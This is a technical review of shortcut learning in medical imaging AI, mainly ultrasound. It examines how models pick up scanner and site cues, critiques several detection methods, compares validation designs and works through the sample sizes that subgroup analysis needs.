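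*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) studied calf images of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the leg arteries, and 142 healthy volunteers. The images came from two machines of the same model. One had 4 broken sensors out of 256 and produced rings of noise. On the other, 32 sensors recorded signals slightly too early.

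The researchers corrected these faults as well as they could and aligned the depth of the skin, but a network could still tell the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 mm, about 1% of the image, it had an AUC of 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one. Traces of the machine were therefore spread through the image, and cropping would not have removed them.

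To find out when a diagnostic model would use these traces, the researchers trained networks to detect the disease and varied how closely the disease was linked to the machine. Each training set had 96 people. Half had the disease, and half were scanned on each machine. The table shows AUCs from the study's supplement for three test sets. Each pair of percentages gives the share of people with the disease among those scanned on machine A, then machine B.

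| Training data | Tested on 75% / 25% | Tested on 50% / 50% | Tested on 25% / 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 62.5% / 37.5% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If a hospital's patients were split 75% / 25%, the network trained on that split would score higher on an ordinary internal test (0.82) than the one trained on balanced data (0.76). Once the link disappears, the network trained on balanced data scores higher. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.68 is 0.57 to 0.79), but the pattern is consistent across the table.

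The networks trained on balanced data seem to have encoded which machine produced an image without relying on it, since their error rates didn't differ noticeably between the two machines. Their early layers contained more information about the machine than about the disease, but in deeper layers, information about the machine declined and information about the disease increased. When the link between machine and disease in the training data was stronger than 62.5% / 37.5%, the final layer contained more information about the machine than about the disease.

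In G-AUDIT's terms, the machine was always detectable but became a shortcut only when it had utility. Disease was much harder to recognise than the machine, which favoured the shortcut. If the disease were easier to recognise, a network might not rely on the machine unless the two were more strongly linked. The two machines were different hardware versions of the same model, so they may have differed more than two identical machines would. Bender and colleagues warn that one machine's traces can also change over time as sensors wear out or software is updated. A hospital that scanned all its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later could therefore create a shortcut with a single machine.

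### What a successful probe can prove

A probe's success is often taken to mean that a model learned the attribute during training. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shows with brain MRI scans why this may be wrong. He tested networks that other teams had trained on large collections of scans, and used probes to predict which of six sites a scan came from. He scored the probes with

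(balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where balanced accuracy is the average share of correct answers per site and K is the number of sites. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The probe identified the site with a score of 0.948 on a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans and 0.956 on an identical network with random weights. A probe on the raw scan, without a network, scored 0.95 even after the scan was shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 values. The site information was already easy to detect in the scans and remained after they passed through a network, so the networks hadn't learned to recognise the site.

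Rahbar recommends reporting the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw image. Wong and colleagues don't report these comparisons, so it is unclear whether the 0.914 for the scanner reflects anything the view classifier learned. The source of the information may not matter to a hospital, because a model can use it either way, but the comparisons help a developer decide what to fix. If an untrained network encodes the scanner equally well, a different training method is unlikely to remove the information.

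Rahbar also found that results from a single split of the data into training and test sets could be misleading. On one split, trained networks appeared to have a clear advantage over the untrained one in 5 of 30 comparisons for age, sex and diagnosis. Averaging over 50 splits left only one of these advantages, and its confidence intervals overlapped.

The amount of scanner information in a model can also be a poor predictor of how well it works on a new scanner. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined 11 models of blood-cell images. Probes identified the scanner very accurately from all 11, with little difference between models. The correlation between a model's probe score and its average loss of accuracy on other datasets was only −0.09, so choosing the model with the lowest score would not have helped a buyer.

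### Comparing the directions of two classifiers

Wong and colleagues use weight space correlation to try to measure both whether a model encodes information about the scanner and whether it uses that information. The method compares the weights the model uses for its diagnosis with those a probe uses to identify the scanner. If both rely on the same combinations of features, the diagnosis may depend on the scanner.

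The method has four steps:

1. Researchers train a linear probe for the scanner on the frozen model. The model's last layer and the probe now each have a list of weights, w, for every possible answer. An answer's score is w · z + b, where z is the image's list of features and b is a constant. The weights can be pictured as an arrow that points in the direction in which the features must move to raise the score fastest.
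2. They find the principal components of the features, which are the directions in which the training images differ most. They keep enough components to cover 99% of the variation, with a minimum of 50, and express both sets of weights in terms of them. This discards directions in which images hardly differ and the weights have little effect.
3. They calculate the cosine similarity between the two arrows, w₁ and w₂, which is (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.
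4. They compare the result with a null distribution, the range of similarities expected between unrelated tasks. In the fetal data, these values formed a narrow peak around 0.

In the view classifier, the arrows for the views and the scanners were nearly at right angles. Wong and colleagues then trained a network to predict the view, the scanner and the other attributes together. This raised the AUC for the scanner to 0.997, but the arrows still had little similarity. They concluded that the classifier encoded the scanner without using it.

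To check that the method would detect a shortcut if there were one, they built two smaller datasets. The balanced one had 300 images of each view from each of three scanners. The biased one had the following numbers of images.

| View | Voluson S | V830 | E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 150 | 150 | 658 |
| Head | 150 | 700 | 150 |
| Femur | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Thorax | 700 | 150 | 150 |

The similarities between views and scanners stayed within the null distribution when the data were balanced but rose when the data were biased, especially in the network trained to predict everything at once.

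Wong and colleagues then applied the method to SA-SonoNet, a model that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. The preterm-birth score had a moderate similarity to cervical length, the main clinical sign of risk, and only a weak similarity to the scanner, which is reassuring. Its similarity to pixel spacing was also moderate, which is harder to interpret. A model needs the pixel spacing to convert a length on the screen into millimetres, but the spacing also depends on the operator's settings. SA-SonoNet receives the pixel spacing as an input, so its features encode it, as expected.

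### Does weight space correlation measure use?

The test on biased data doesn't prove that the method detects shortcuts, because Wong and colleagues had no independent evidence that the network had learned one. The network identified views with 98.3% accuracy after training on the biased data and 99.0% after training on the balanced data. Someone who knew only the scanner could have guessed the view correctly in 52% of the biased images, compared with 25% without that knowledge. Knowing the scanner would have added little to the accuracy of a network that recognised the anatomy almost perfectly. Testing the network on images with the opposite link between scanner and view, as Bender and colleagues did with their two machines, would have shown whether it used the scanner.

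The similarity could instead have risen because the researchers trained the scanner probe on the biased images too. Most femur and thorax images in that set came from the Voluson S, so a probe could predict the Voluson S by recognising a femur or a thorax. Its arrow would then resemble those of the view classifier even if the classifier ignored the scanner. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a high similarity doesn't show which attribute helps predict the other, yet they still call it a reliable indicator of shortcut learning. Training the probe on balanced images would remove this explanation.

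For both smaller datasets, the view classifier's AUC is oddly low, at about 0.75, although its accuracy is 98% or more. This may be because one of the four views was missing from the test images and counted as 0 in the average.

The null distribution may also be unsuitable because it compares weights from separately trained networks. The seventh feature in one network need not represent the same thing as the seventh in another, so their weight vectors would probably be nearly perpendicular however much the tasks had in common. A better comparison would keep the same frozen network, shuffle the scanner labels many times and train a new probe after each shuffle. The number of components also matters because random vectors in k dimensions have an average similarity of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√k, which is 0.14 for 50 components. A similarity of 0.2 would therefore be weak evidence with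 50 components and much stronger evidence with 500.

A low similarity can also be misleading. In an invented example with two components, changing from scanner Y to scanner X shifts an image's features by (9, −1), and the features have variances of 9 and 1. A linear discriminant, a common type of probe, divides each shift by the variance, so its weights are (1, −1). If the diagnostic weights are (1, 1), the similarity is 0, but changing the scanner still raises the diagnostic score by 9 − 1 = 8. This contradicts Wong and colleagues' claim that a low similarity rules out shortcut learning as the cause of poor performance on a new scanner.

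The preterm-birth results are also hard to interpret because some of the probes predicted poorly. Birth weight had a strong similarity to the preterm-birth score, although the probe could barely predict it (AUC 0.612). Wong and colleagues reasonably dismiss this similarity as meaningless because the model hardly encoded birth weight. But a poor probe can also produce a misleadingly low similarity. The scanner probe had an AUC of 0.772 and an F1 score of only 0.304, so its weak similarity to the preterm-birth score is not strong evidence that the model ignores the scanner.

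SA-SonoNet's last step also has no trained weights to compare. It averages a grid of 14 by 18 values, so the researchers represented it as a vector of 252 ones. Its similarity to the probe's weights then depends on whether those weights mostly have the same sign. It would be simpler to compare the model's scores across scanners among women with the same outcome and similar cervical lengths, much as other studies of preterm-birth models have compared accuracy between groups.

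Finally, the method examines one attribute at a time and only linear relationships, so it could miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of scanner and depth setting. These results come from the December 2025 preprint. The paper has since passed peer review and appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conference, but the main objections would apply to any version that used the same experiments. Its result for the view classifier is plausible because anatomy predicts the view so well, but it is weaker evidence about harder tasks such as predicting preterm birth.

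### Changing how much a model encodes

A more direct way to test whether a model uses site information is to change that information in its features and see whether the predictions change. Rahbar trained a classifier to predict the site from a network's features, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated the process. This did no harm when the network had to predict a single label for each scan, but it made the network's outlines of brain structures worse. This doesn't prove that outlining depended on site information, because the removed directions may also have contained anatomical information.

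Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, test for shortcuts by training many versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees. If the model uses the attribute as a shortcut, versions that encode it more strongly should treat patient groups more unequally. They tested this method, called ShorT, on chest X-rays and photographs of skin, not ultrasound.

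For the X-rays, the main diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age. The researchers added a second output that predicted age from the same features as the diagnosis. During training, a positive setting on this output pushed the features to contain more information about age, and a negative setting pushed them to contain less. With 25 settings and five repetitions of each, they had 125 models. For each one, they measured:

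- how much it encoded age, using the average error of a linear probe, where a larger error means less encoding;
- how unfair it was, using the extent to which its rates of true and false positives changed with age.

They then calculated Spearman's correlation between how much the models encoded about age and how fair they were. A negative value means that models that encoded less about age were fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

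| Task and training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, diseased patients 11 years older on average | −0.668 | less than 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, ages balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne, skin photographs | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The method found a strong shortcut where the researchers had strengthened the link with age and none where they had removed it. The experiment also provides the clearest evidence that encoding information is different from using it. Among models whose probes predicted age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on biased data.

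The biased data also raised the average AUC from 0.882 to 0.901. As with the two photoacoustic machines, the models that relied on the shortcut would have scored higher on an ordinary test.

The acne result is less convincing. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and the models encoded age strongly and performed unequally by age. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause because the correlation (−0.177) wasn't significant. But it is close to the −0.224 that they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, and the experiment may have been unable to detect a weak effect. The p-values also depend on how many models the researchers train, so they are a poor measure of how much harm a shortcut would do.

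An ultrasound developer could adapt ShorT by replacing age with the scanner, and unfairness by age with differences in error rates between scanners. The developer would need enough diseased and healthy patients on each scanner to measure those rates. They would also have to train many models, which a hospital that buys finished software can't do. The result would apply to the developer's training method and data, not to the specific model on sale.

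### Combining many tests of a model's features

Hospitals and auditors are more likely to be able to use methods that need only a model's features. The preprint *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that combines more than 20 methods of detecting shortcuts. The preprint compares 13 of them using features alone. The methods include probes, searches for clusters of patients, and comparisons of predictions between groups. The software checks whether the features still contain information about an attribute after allowing for the diagnosis, and counts how many methods find it.

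This count should be treated with caution because three of the 13 methods always flagged a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. In the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex, depending on the model, but only 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did when the three unreliable methods were excluded. For every model tested, the same methods also flagged both age and race, although these two attributes divide patients very differently. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no thresholds, which hide differences in the strength of the evidence.

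On the artificial data, requiring at least 7 of the 12 methods to agree eliminated false alarms. But only 5 methods responded to the weakest shortcut, including the three that always respond, so this rule would have missed it. In the X-rays, the linear probes detected sex but not race, while other methods flagged both. The researchers suggest that information about race was present in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect. They may be right, but some of the methods that flagged race were unreliable.

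Cajas and colleagues did not test ShortKit-ML on ultrasound, and they state that finding an attribute in a model's features doesn't show that the model relies on it. A high count from the software is therefore best treated as a reason to run a paired test.

### Scanner information in ultrasound foundation models

A foundation model is trained on a large, general collection of images so that other developers can reuse its features for many tasks. Scanner information encoded in those features therefore matters more than it would in a model with one fixed purpose. Even if the foundation model's developers don't use this information, a hospital may train a cancer classifier on the same features with data in which scanner and cancer are linked. The classifier could then learn the shortcut from a few hundred images.

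Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how well the scanner can be identified from an ultrasound foundation model's features. Among the closest studies, *US-JEPA* used linear probes to compare publicly available ultrasound foundation models on eight clinical tasks. *EchoAlign* (2026) also used probes for clinical tasks, and compared six heart ultrasound models by scanner manufacturer and hospital. Such a comparison can show that a model is less accurate on one make of scanner, but not whether its features identify the make.

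Existing data already make a direct test possible. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, which describes SonoBase, brought together 53 public datasets and recorded the scanner manufacturer and model. An auditor could train probes to identify the scanner from the features of several foundation models, and from those of an untrained network for comparison. The probes would have to distinguish scanners within a single dataset, because otherwise they might recognise the dataset instead. To test whether disease classifiers use scanner information, the auditor could train them on the same features, using data in which the disease is more common on one scanner, and then test them on patients for whom that link is reversed.

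## What can testing at other sites establish?

Testing a model at other sites shows whether it stays accurate when the patients, staff and scanners change. It doesn't explain a fall in accuracy, which can have several causes besides a shortcut. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut may be present at the new sites.

### Six ways to choose the test data

Validation designs differ in what is new to the model when developers test it. The table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest.

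| Design | What is new in the test data | Shortcuts it can expose | Shortcuts that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of images | Individual images | Almost none | Recognising the patient, on-screen marks, scanner texture, hospital habits |
| Split by patient | Patients | Recognising the patient | On-screen marks, scanner texture, hospital habits |
| Split by date | Patients and period | Cues that changed, such as the texture of a replaced scanner | Cues that stayed the same |
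| Leave one site out | Patients, staff and often equipment | Cues peculiar to one hospital | Cues common to the whole group of hospitals |
| Fully external | Hospitals outside the developers' group | Cues peculiar to that group | Cues common to most hospitals, such as calipers |
| Prospective | Images collected after the model is finished | Cues that depend on how hospitals select and mark archived images | Habits of the hospitals in the trial |

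A random split allows leakage, because images of one patient can end up in both the training and test data. The problem also occurs outside ultrasound. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), which deals with electrical recordings of the uterus, cites other biomedical studies in which leakage markedly inflated the results.

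Splitting data by patient prevents leakage but keeps other conditions the same in training and testing. *Artificial intelligence models are more accurate at estimating gestational age* (Shaun, 2023) describes a Google Health study that tested three models on 404 people from a cohort of 3,842. The best model's average error was 1.51 days smaller than that of the standard measurements. Because the test participants came from the same cohort, the result is little evidence of how the model would perform at hospitals with different equipment and practices.

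Splitting the data by date means training the model on older examinations and testing it on newer ones. If the department replaced its scanners in between, the test can show that a model relied on image features specific to the old scanners.

In leave-one-site-out testing, developers with data from 20 hospitals train a model on 19, test it on the twentieth, and repeat this until they have tested on every hospital. This tests the training method, because each round produces a slightly different model. If the developers then train a final version on all 20 hospitals and sell it, they have not tested that version on data from a new hospital.

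In a fully external test, the developers finish the model and then run it at hospitals that supplied no data for its development. If they adjust it using some of a new hospital's patients, that hospital is no longer external, and testing on its remaining patients only separates the development and test data by patient.

A prospective test collects images after the model is finished, ideally in the way the hospital would use the model, but not necessarily at new hospitals. *Fetal biometry and amniotic fluid volume assessment end-to-end automation using Deep Learning* describes models trained on 172,293 Moroccan images and some public datasets, then tested on video clips of 172 pregnant people at four Moroccan centres. Testing on clips could expose a reliance on calipers, which operators usually add after freezing the picture. Archived images from another country might not expose that, but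 they would be better at exposing a reliance on Moroccan equipment or practice. The order of the table is therefore only a rough guide.

### Ovarian tumours at 20 centres

In *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025) left out one centre at a time to test models that distinguish benign from malignant ovarian tumours. They collected 17,119 images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. One centre had only eight malignant cases, so they used its patients only for training. They tested 19 models, one for each of the other centres, on 2,660 patients in total, of whom 1,085 had malignant tumours.

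The models' F1 score was 83.5%, compared with 79.5% for expert examiners and 74.1% for non-experts who judged the same images. The models did better than both groups at every centre except Monza and Cagliari.

The researchers chose patients in a way that made some shortcuts less useful. They asked each centre for consecutive malignant cases and for benign cases examined just before or after them. This made the examination date a poor clue to the diagnosis, along with any scanner that a centre had used only in certain years. Matching by date wouldn't help if a centre sent suspicious cases to one machine and routine cases to another on the same day.

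In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a model on data from a centre that had also supplied training data, and the results were inflated. Training on that centre's data must have helped the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned a shortcut or useful information about the centre's patients and equipment.

Christiansen and colleagues found that the models matched or surpassed the experts on each of the eight most common ultrasound systems. However, 91.8% of the data came from GE machines, 4.8% from Samsung, 1.4% from Philips and 1.2% from Mindray. If these shares also apply to the test patients, only about 15 of the malignant cases came from Philips machines and 13 from Mindray. Most of the new hospitals had GE machines, which also produced most of the training data, so a shortcut based on GE's image processing could have gone undetected.

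The researchers also checked whether the models used on-screen marks. Gynaecology residents had cropped each training image to the lesion and marked text inside the crop for removal. Running the models on uncropped images lowered accuracy only marginally, and leaving the text in place also made little difference. But cropping had removed the text at the edge of the screen from the training images, so the models can't have learned to link that text with cancer. These checks show that unfamiliar text has little effect on accuracy, but they don't test the marks the models could have learned from.

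The residents left the calipers in the images. Every patient had a lesion, so the presence of calipers probably gave little information about the diagnosis. Their number and position might give more, because an operator who sees something suspicious inside a cyst may measure that as well. If operators do this in all eight countries, leaving out one centre wouldn't expose a model's reliance on calipers. Christiansen and colleagues present a few saliency maps that don't highlight calipers, but they don't report a paired test with the calipers removed.

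### Fetal views in six other countries

The difficulty is greater when every new site also has a new scanner. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify fetal views on images of 1,792 patients from two Spanish hospitals. They tested it on images of 1,008 patients from Denmark and 25 patients each from Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria.

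The network's average AUC in Denmark was above 0.95 once it had trained on more than 500 Spanish images. Its performance was generally lower and less consistent in the African countries. Algeria was an exception, with an average AUC of 0.979 when the network had more than 1,000 training images.

Each African country used one scanner model, so results by country were also results by scanner. Algeria used a Voluson S8, which the Spanish hospitals also had. This may be why the network did well in Algeria, but Algeria also differed from the other countries in its patients and operators. Separating these explanations would have required two or more scanner models in one country, or the same model in two or more of the countries.

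Sendra-Balcells and colleagues then adjusted the network's last four layers using images of some patients from each African country. The AUC rose to between 0.986 and 1.00, and images of only four to six patients were enough for most of the gain. However, the way the researchers filled gaps in the data could have created a shortcut.

None of the African datasets had images in the "other" category, and those from Uganda and Ghana had no images of the thorax. The researchers filled the missing categories with Spanish images. When they adjusted the network for Ghana, for example, the head, abdomen and femur images were Ghanaian and the "other" images were Spanish. The network could therefore learn to call an image "other" if it looked Spanish. This rule would raise its score, because no Ghanaian image in the study belonged in that category. In a Ghanaian clinic, many frames would show something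 else, such as the placenta, and the same rule would make the network label them as standard views.

The study doesn't show that the network learned this rule. The Spanish operators had avoided calipers where possible, and the researchers cropped out manufacturers' logos and scanner controls but didn't test for shortcuts based on the scanner. Sendra-Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the African datasets were incomplete and recommend testing the missing categories.

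### Preterm birth, by patient and by image

Predicting preterm birth is harder than recognising a femur, so a weak cue can contribute more to a model's accuracy. *The Combined Use of Cervical Ultrasound and Deep Learning Improves the Detection* (Sejer, Pegios and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for this task, developed with 7,862 images of the cervix from 4,224 Danish pregnancies, half of which ended in spontaneous preterm birth. The model's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for cervical length, the usual measurement. At 85% specificity, the model identified 51% of the preterm births, compared with 41% for cervical length.

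The study covered 19 hospital sites and different ultrasound machines, and the researchers report that the model had a higher AUC than cervical length in every subgroup. A multi-site test is external only if the test hospitals supplied no training data. All 19 sites were also in one country with similar maternity care, and the hospitals did not systematically record why each woman was scanned. If some sites scanned mainly women with symptoms and others scanned women with risk factors, a site's habits could be associated with the outcome.

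A model can outperform cervical length in every subgroup and still do much worse in some subgroups than in others. *The Cervix in Context* (2026) looked for such differences. Cervical length lost the most accuracy across physiological and other patient characteristics, while the deep-learning model was more sensitive to image characteristics. The model did much better on images that showed a wide area around the cervix.

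This could be a sign of a shortcut, because operators set the width of the view and may choose different settings for women they are worried about. It could also mean that the extra anatomy is useful. In 70% of the preterm births, Sejer and colleagues' saliency maps highlighted the inner lining of the lower uterus, which a narrow view might cut off. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* notes that both studies mainly compare performance between groups, which doesn't directly measure whether a model uses a particular attribute.

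A study under way in Copenhagen should help to separate the two explanations. Rigshospitalet's *The Impact of Image Acquisition in Cervical Ultrasound on AI-Based Prediction* began in March 2026, with a planned enrolment of 2,000 women. It tests whether an existing preterm-birth model performs differently when the image settings change. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, the women are attending a routine second-trimester scan at a single hospital, so the scan itself won't be a sign that someone was worried. However, the study excludes women with inadequate images, so it can't show how the model performs on the worst images.

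### Why accuracy can fall without a shortcut

*Artificial intelligence based on ultrasound for initial diagnosis of malignant ovarian cancer*, a meta-analysis, reports an AUC of 0.98 for internal tests and 0.91 for external ones. It suggests that differences between patients and between hospitals' working practices may explain the gap. The gap measures how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital only if the same models contributed to both figures.

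At least four things other than a shortcut can lower a model's accuracy at a new site.

A cheaper scanner or a less experienced operator may produce images that lack the necessary detail. Human readers would usually do worse on these images too, so their performance is a useful comparison.

A model's results can differ between sites because the patients differ. In the ovarian study, the models correctly identified 87.3% of surgically removed benign tumours as benign. Among 233 patients in Stockholm whose tumours doctors had only monitored, the figure was 92.7%. One would expect this difference, because surgeons tend to remove the benign tumours that look more worrying. A model moved from a clinic that mostly monitors patients to a surgical centre would therefore appear to get worse.

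A model's measured specificity can fall at a new site simply because the site labels tumours differently. Christiansen and colleagues counted borderline tumours as malignant, and their test data included 239 of them. Suppose a new hospital with the same patients counted these tumours as benign. If the models had flagged all 239 as malignant, their specificity would fall from 87% to 76%, even though the images and the models' outputs were the same.

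**Anatomy that looks different.** A new scanner may show the same structure with a softer edge or a different shade of grey. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* notes that this can put images outside the range in which the model learned to make decisions. The model may therefore perform worse even if it was using the right structure.

A shortcut can also be present without causing the drop in accuracy at another site. In the study of fetal views with and without calipers, painting out the caliper marks in the training images barely changed accuracy on images from another country.

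### Separating the hospital from the scanner

Developers can narrow down the cause of a drop in performance by comparing scanners within each hospital and hospitals within each scanner type. In this invented example, a model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in its original study. Two new hospitals, P and Q, each use scanners X and Y equally for diseased and healthy patients. The columns show three possible results, with sensitivity first and specificity second.

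| | Loss follows the hospital | Loss follows the scanner | Scores shift with the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital P, scanner X | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 95% / 65% |
| Hospital P, scanner Y | 90% / 90% | 70% / 70% | 65% / 95% |
| Hospital Q, scanner X | 70% / 70% | 90% / 90% | 95% / 65% |
| Hospital Q, scanner Y | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 65% / 95% |

If the model does badly at hospital Q on both scanners, the likely causes are Q's patients, operators or labels. A shortcut based on the make of scanner wouldn't produce this pattern, but one based on Q's presets or marking habits could.

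If the drop in performance is associated with the scanner, the model misses more disease and raises more false alarms on scanner Y at both hospitals. Either poor images or anatomy that looks different on Y would explain this.

If the scores shift with the scanner, the model calls too many patients diseased on scanner X and too few on scanner Y. This suggests a shortcut if most of the diseased patients in the training data were scanned on X, just as it would if one patient's scores differed between the two machines. If disease and scanner were not linked in the training data, a simpler explanation is that Y's images are darker or smoother in a way that happens to lower the scores.

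The last two patterns would give the same overall results for each hospital, with sensitivity and specificity of 80% at both P and Q. The developers would know that the model had become less accurate, but not whether it needed better images or had learned to recognise the scanner.

Hospitals don't usually assign patients to scanners at random, so a difference in results between two scanners may be partly due to differences between the patients. Developers can compare patients with similar disease, but scanning the same patients on both scanners is more reliable.

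The comparison is impossible if each hospital has only one scanner model and no two hospitals have the same one. Adding more hospitals of this kind would show how much accuracy varies, but not why. The African part of the fetal study had a similar problem because no two countries used the same scanner model.

### When the result at a new site is good

A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well at a new site if that site uses the same scanner or marks its images in the same way. Newswise's *AI-Enabled Ultrasound Revolutionizes Gestational* describes a study of 400 pregnant people in Zambia and North Carolina. Novices using an AI tool estimated gestational age as accurately as expert sonographers. The patients and health systems were very different, but the tool ran on the same handheld device, the Butterfly iQ+, in both places. The study therefore supports using the tool on that device,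 but doesn't show whether it would work on another. This limitation matters less than usual because the tool is built into the device.

A model can also score well because its task is easier than it sounds. Ultrasound AI (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its software for predicting delivery dates, and cited an R² of 0.92 from a study with the University of Kentucky. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for, and most of the variation in days until delivery comes from how far along the pregnancy was at the scan.

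A model can have a high R² for time to delivery without being able to identify which babies will arrive early. Suppose scans are spread evenly between weeks 10 and 38 of pregnancy, and deliveries scatter around week 40 with a standard deviation of two weeks. A model that read gestational age perfectly and assumed every baby would arrive at 40 weeks would have an R² of about 0.94. The company's study, *Perinatal artificial intelligence in ultrasound (PAIR) study* (2025), reports an R² of only 0.48 for spontaneous preterm births alone.

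UA.News' *Chile* reports a later, harder test, in which researchers ran the model on archived images from 2,550 pregnancies at four public hospitals in Chile that were new to the model. Using images from around week 23, the model had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that when it compared a pregnancy that ended in preterm birth with one that didn't, it picked out the preterm one 86% of the time. Because the scans were taken at about the same stage of pregnancy, gestational age alone can't explain this result.

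UA.News reports that the model was about as accurate for migrants, who made up a third of the participants, as for Chilean women. It doesn't give results by scanner or mention a test for shortcuts. Clinicians may take extra views or measurements of a woman they are worried about, and the model could use these as a cue at any hospital with the same practice. The lead researcher advises the company, and the researchers call the findings on preterm birth preliminary.

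If disease rates differ between the new sites, pooling their data can also make the model's performance look better than it is at any single site, as the mammography study showed.

### How many diseased cases a subgroup needs

Results by scanner are useful only if enough patients with the disease were scanned on each one. Sensitivity is calculated from these patients alone, so including thousands of healthy patients doesn't make the estimate more precise.

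Suppose a model finds 17 of 20 diseased patients on one scanner and 170 of 200 on another. Its sensitivity is 85% on both. The Wilson method, which works better than simpler formulas when numbers are small, gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of diseased patients and z is 1.96.

| Diseased patients | Found by the model | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
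|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 200 | 170 | 85% | 79% to 89% |

With 20 diseased patients, the model might be missing one case in 20 or more than one in three. The centre that Christiansen and colleagues excluded had only eight malignant cases. If a model had found seven of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would have run from 53% to 98%. The 19 centres they tested had an average of 57 malignant cases each. With that many cases, the interval for a sensitivity of 85% would be about 74% to 92%.

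Comparing two scanners takes even more patients because both figures are uncertain. Suppose sensitivity is 85% on scanner X and 70% on scanner Y. With separate groups of 20 diseased patients, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −10 to 40 points, which includes no difference. With 200 in each group, it runs from about 7 to 23. Finding "no significant difference between scanners" in small groups is therefore very little evidence that the model works equally well on both.

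Comparing more subgroups makes it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for a real one. If a developer runs eight independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences exist, there is a 34% chance that at least one will look significant. Naming the suspected scanner and the direction of the expected error before looking at the results helps prevent this mistake.

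Several images of one patient provide less information than the same number of images of different patients. Sejer and colleagues give a 95% interval of 50% to 53% for their model's sensitivity. Even if all of the study's approximately 2,112 preterm births were in the test data, one would expect an interval about four points wide. Theirs is three points wide, which may mean that the calculation counted images instead of patients. That would make the result look slightly more certain than it is. The effect would be much larger in a subgroup of 20 patients with ten images each.

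Testing a model on scanner subgroups requires a large sample when the outcome is rare. If 5% of the 2,000 women in the Rigshospitalet study have a spontaneous preterm birth, that gives 100 cases. A sensitivity of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%, even before the cases are divided by image setting. The study could still detect a fairly small effect if the sonographers recorded each woman at several settings, because each woman would serve as her own comparison.

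If each machine scans different patients, a hospital with the same 5% rate would need to scan 4,000 women per machine to get 200 cases on each. Developers can avoid this by selecting 200 diseased and 200 healthy patients per machine from the archives. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUC remain meaningful in such a sample if the selected patients are typical of their groups. The share of flagged patients who have the disease is not meaningful, because half of the sample has the disease, compared with one in 20 of the hospital's patients.

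## What should be required before an ultrasound model is adopted?

Before adopting an ultrasound model, a hospital should ask for separate results for each scanner and site, run paired tests on the most likely shortcut cues, and try the model on its own patients. American guidance already recommends breaking down results by scanner and site. No major regulation or reporting guideline appears to require a specific test for shortcuts.

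### What developers do now

Few developers look for shortcuts unless they are studying the problem. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues found that most medical-imaging studies neither report shortcuts nor test for them. They analysed 37 of the 173 papers in their review in detail. All 37 are about detecting or reducing shortcut learning, so we can't use them to estimate what share of ordinary studies skip such tests. The review calls for standard benchmarks and automated detection tools.

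No recent review appears to have counted how many ultrasound studies test for shortcuts. Even careful studies, such as those of Christiansen and colleagues on ovarian tumours and Sendra-Balcells and colleagues on fetal views, dealt with only some of the likely shortcuts.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption that frees some decision-support tools from regulation as medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* shows that the FDA kept this restriction when it revised its policy in January 2026.

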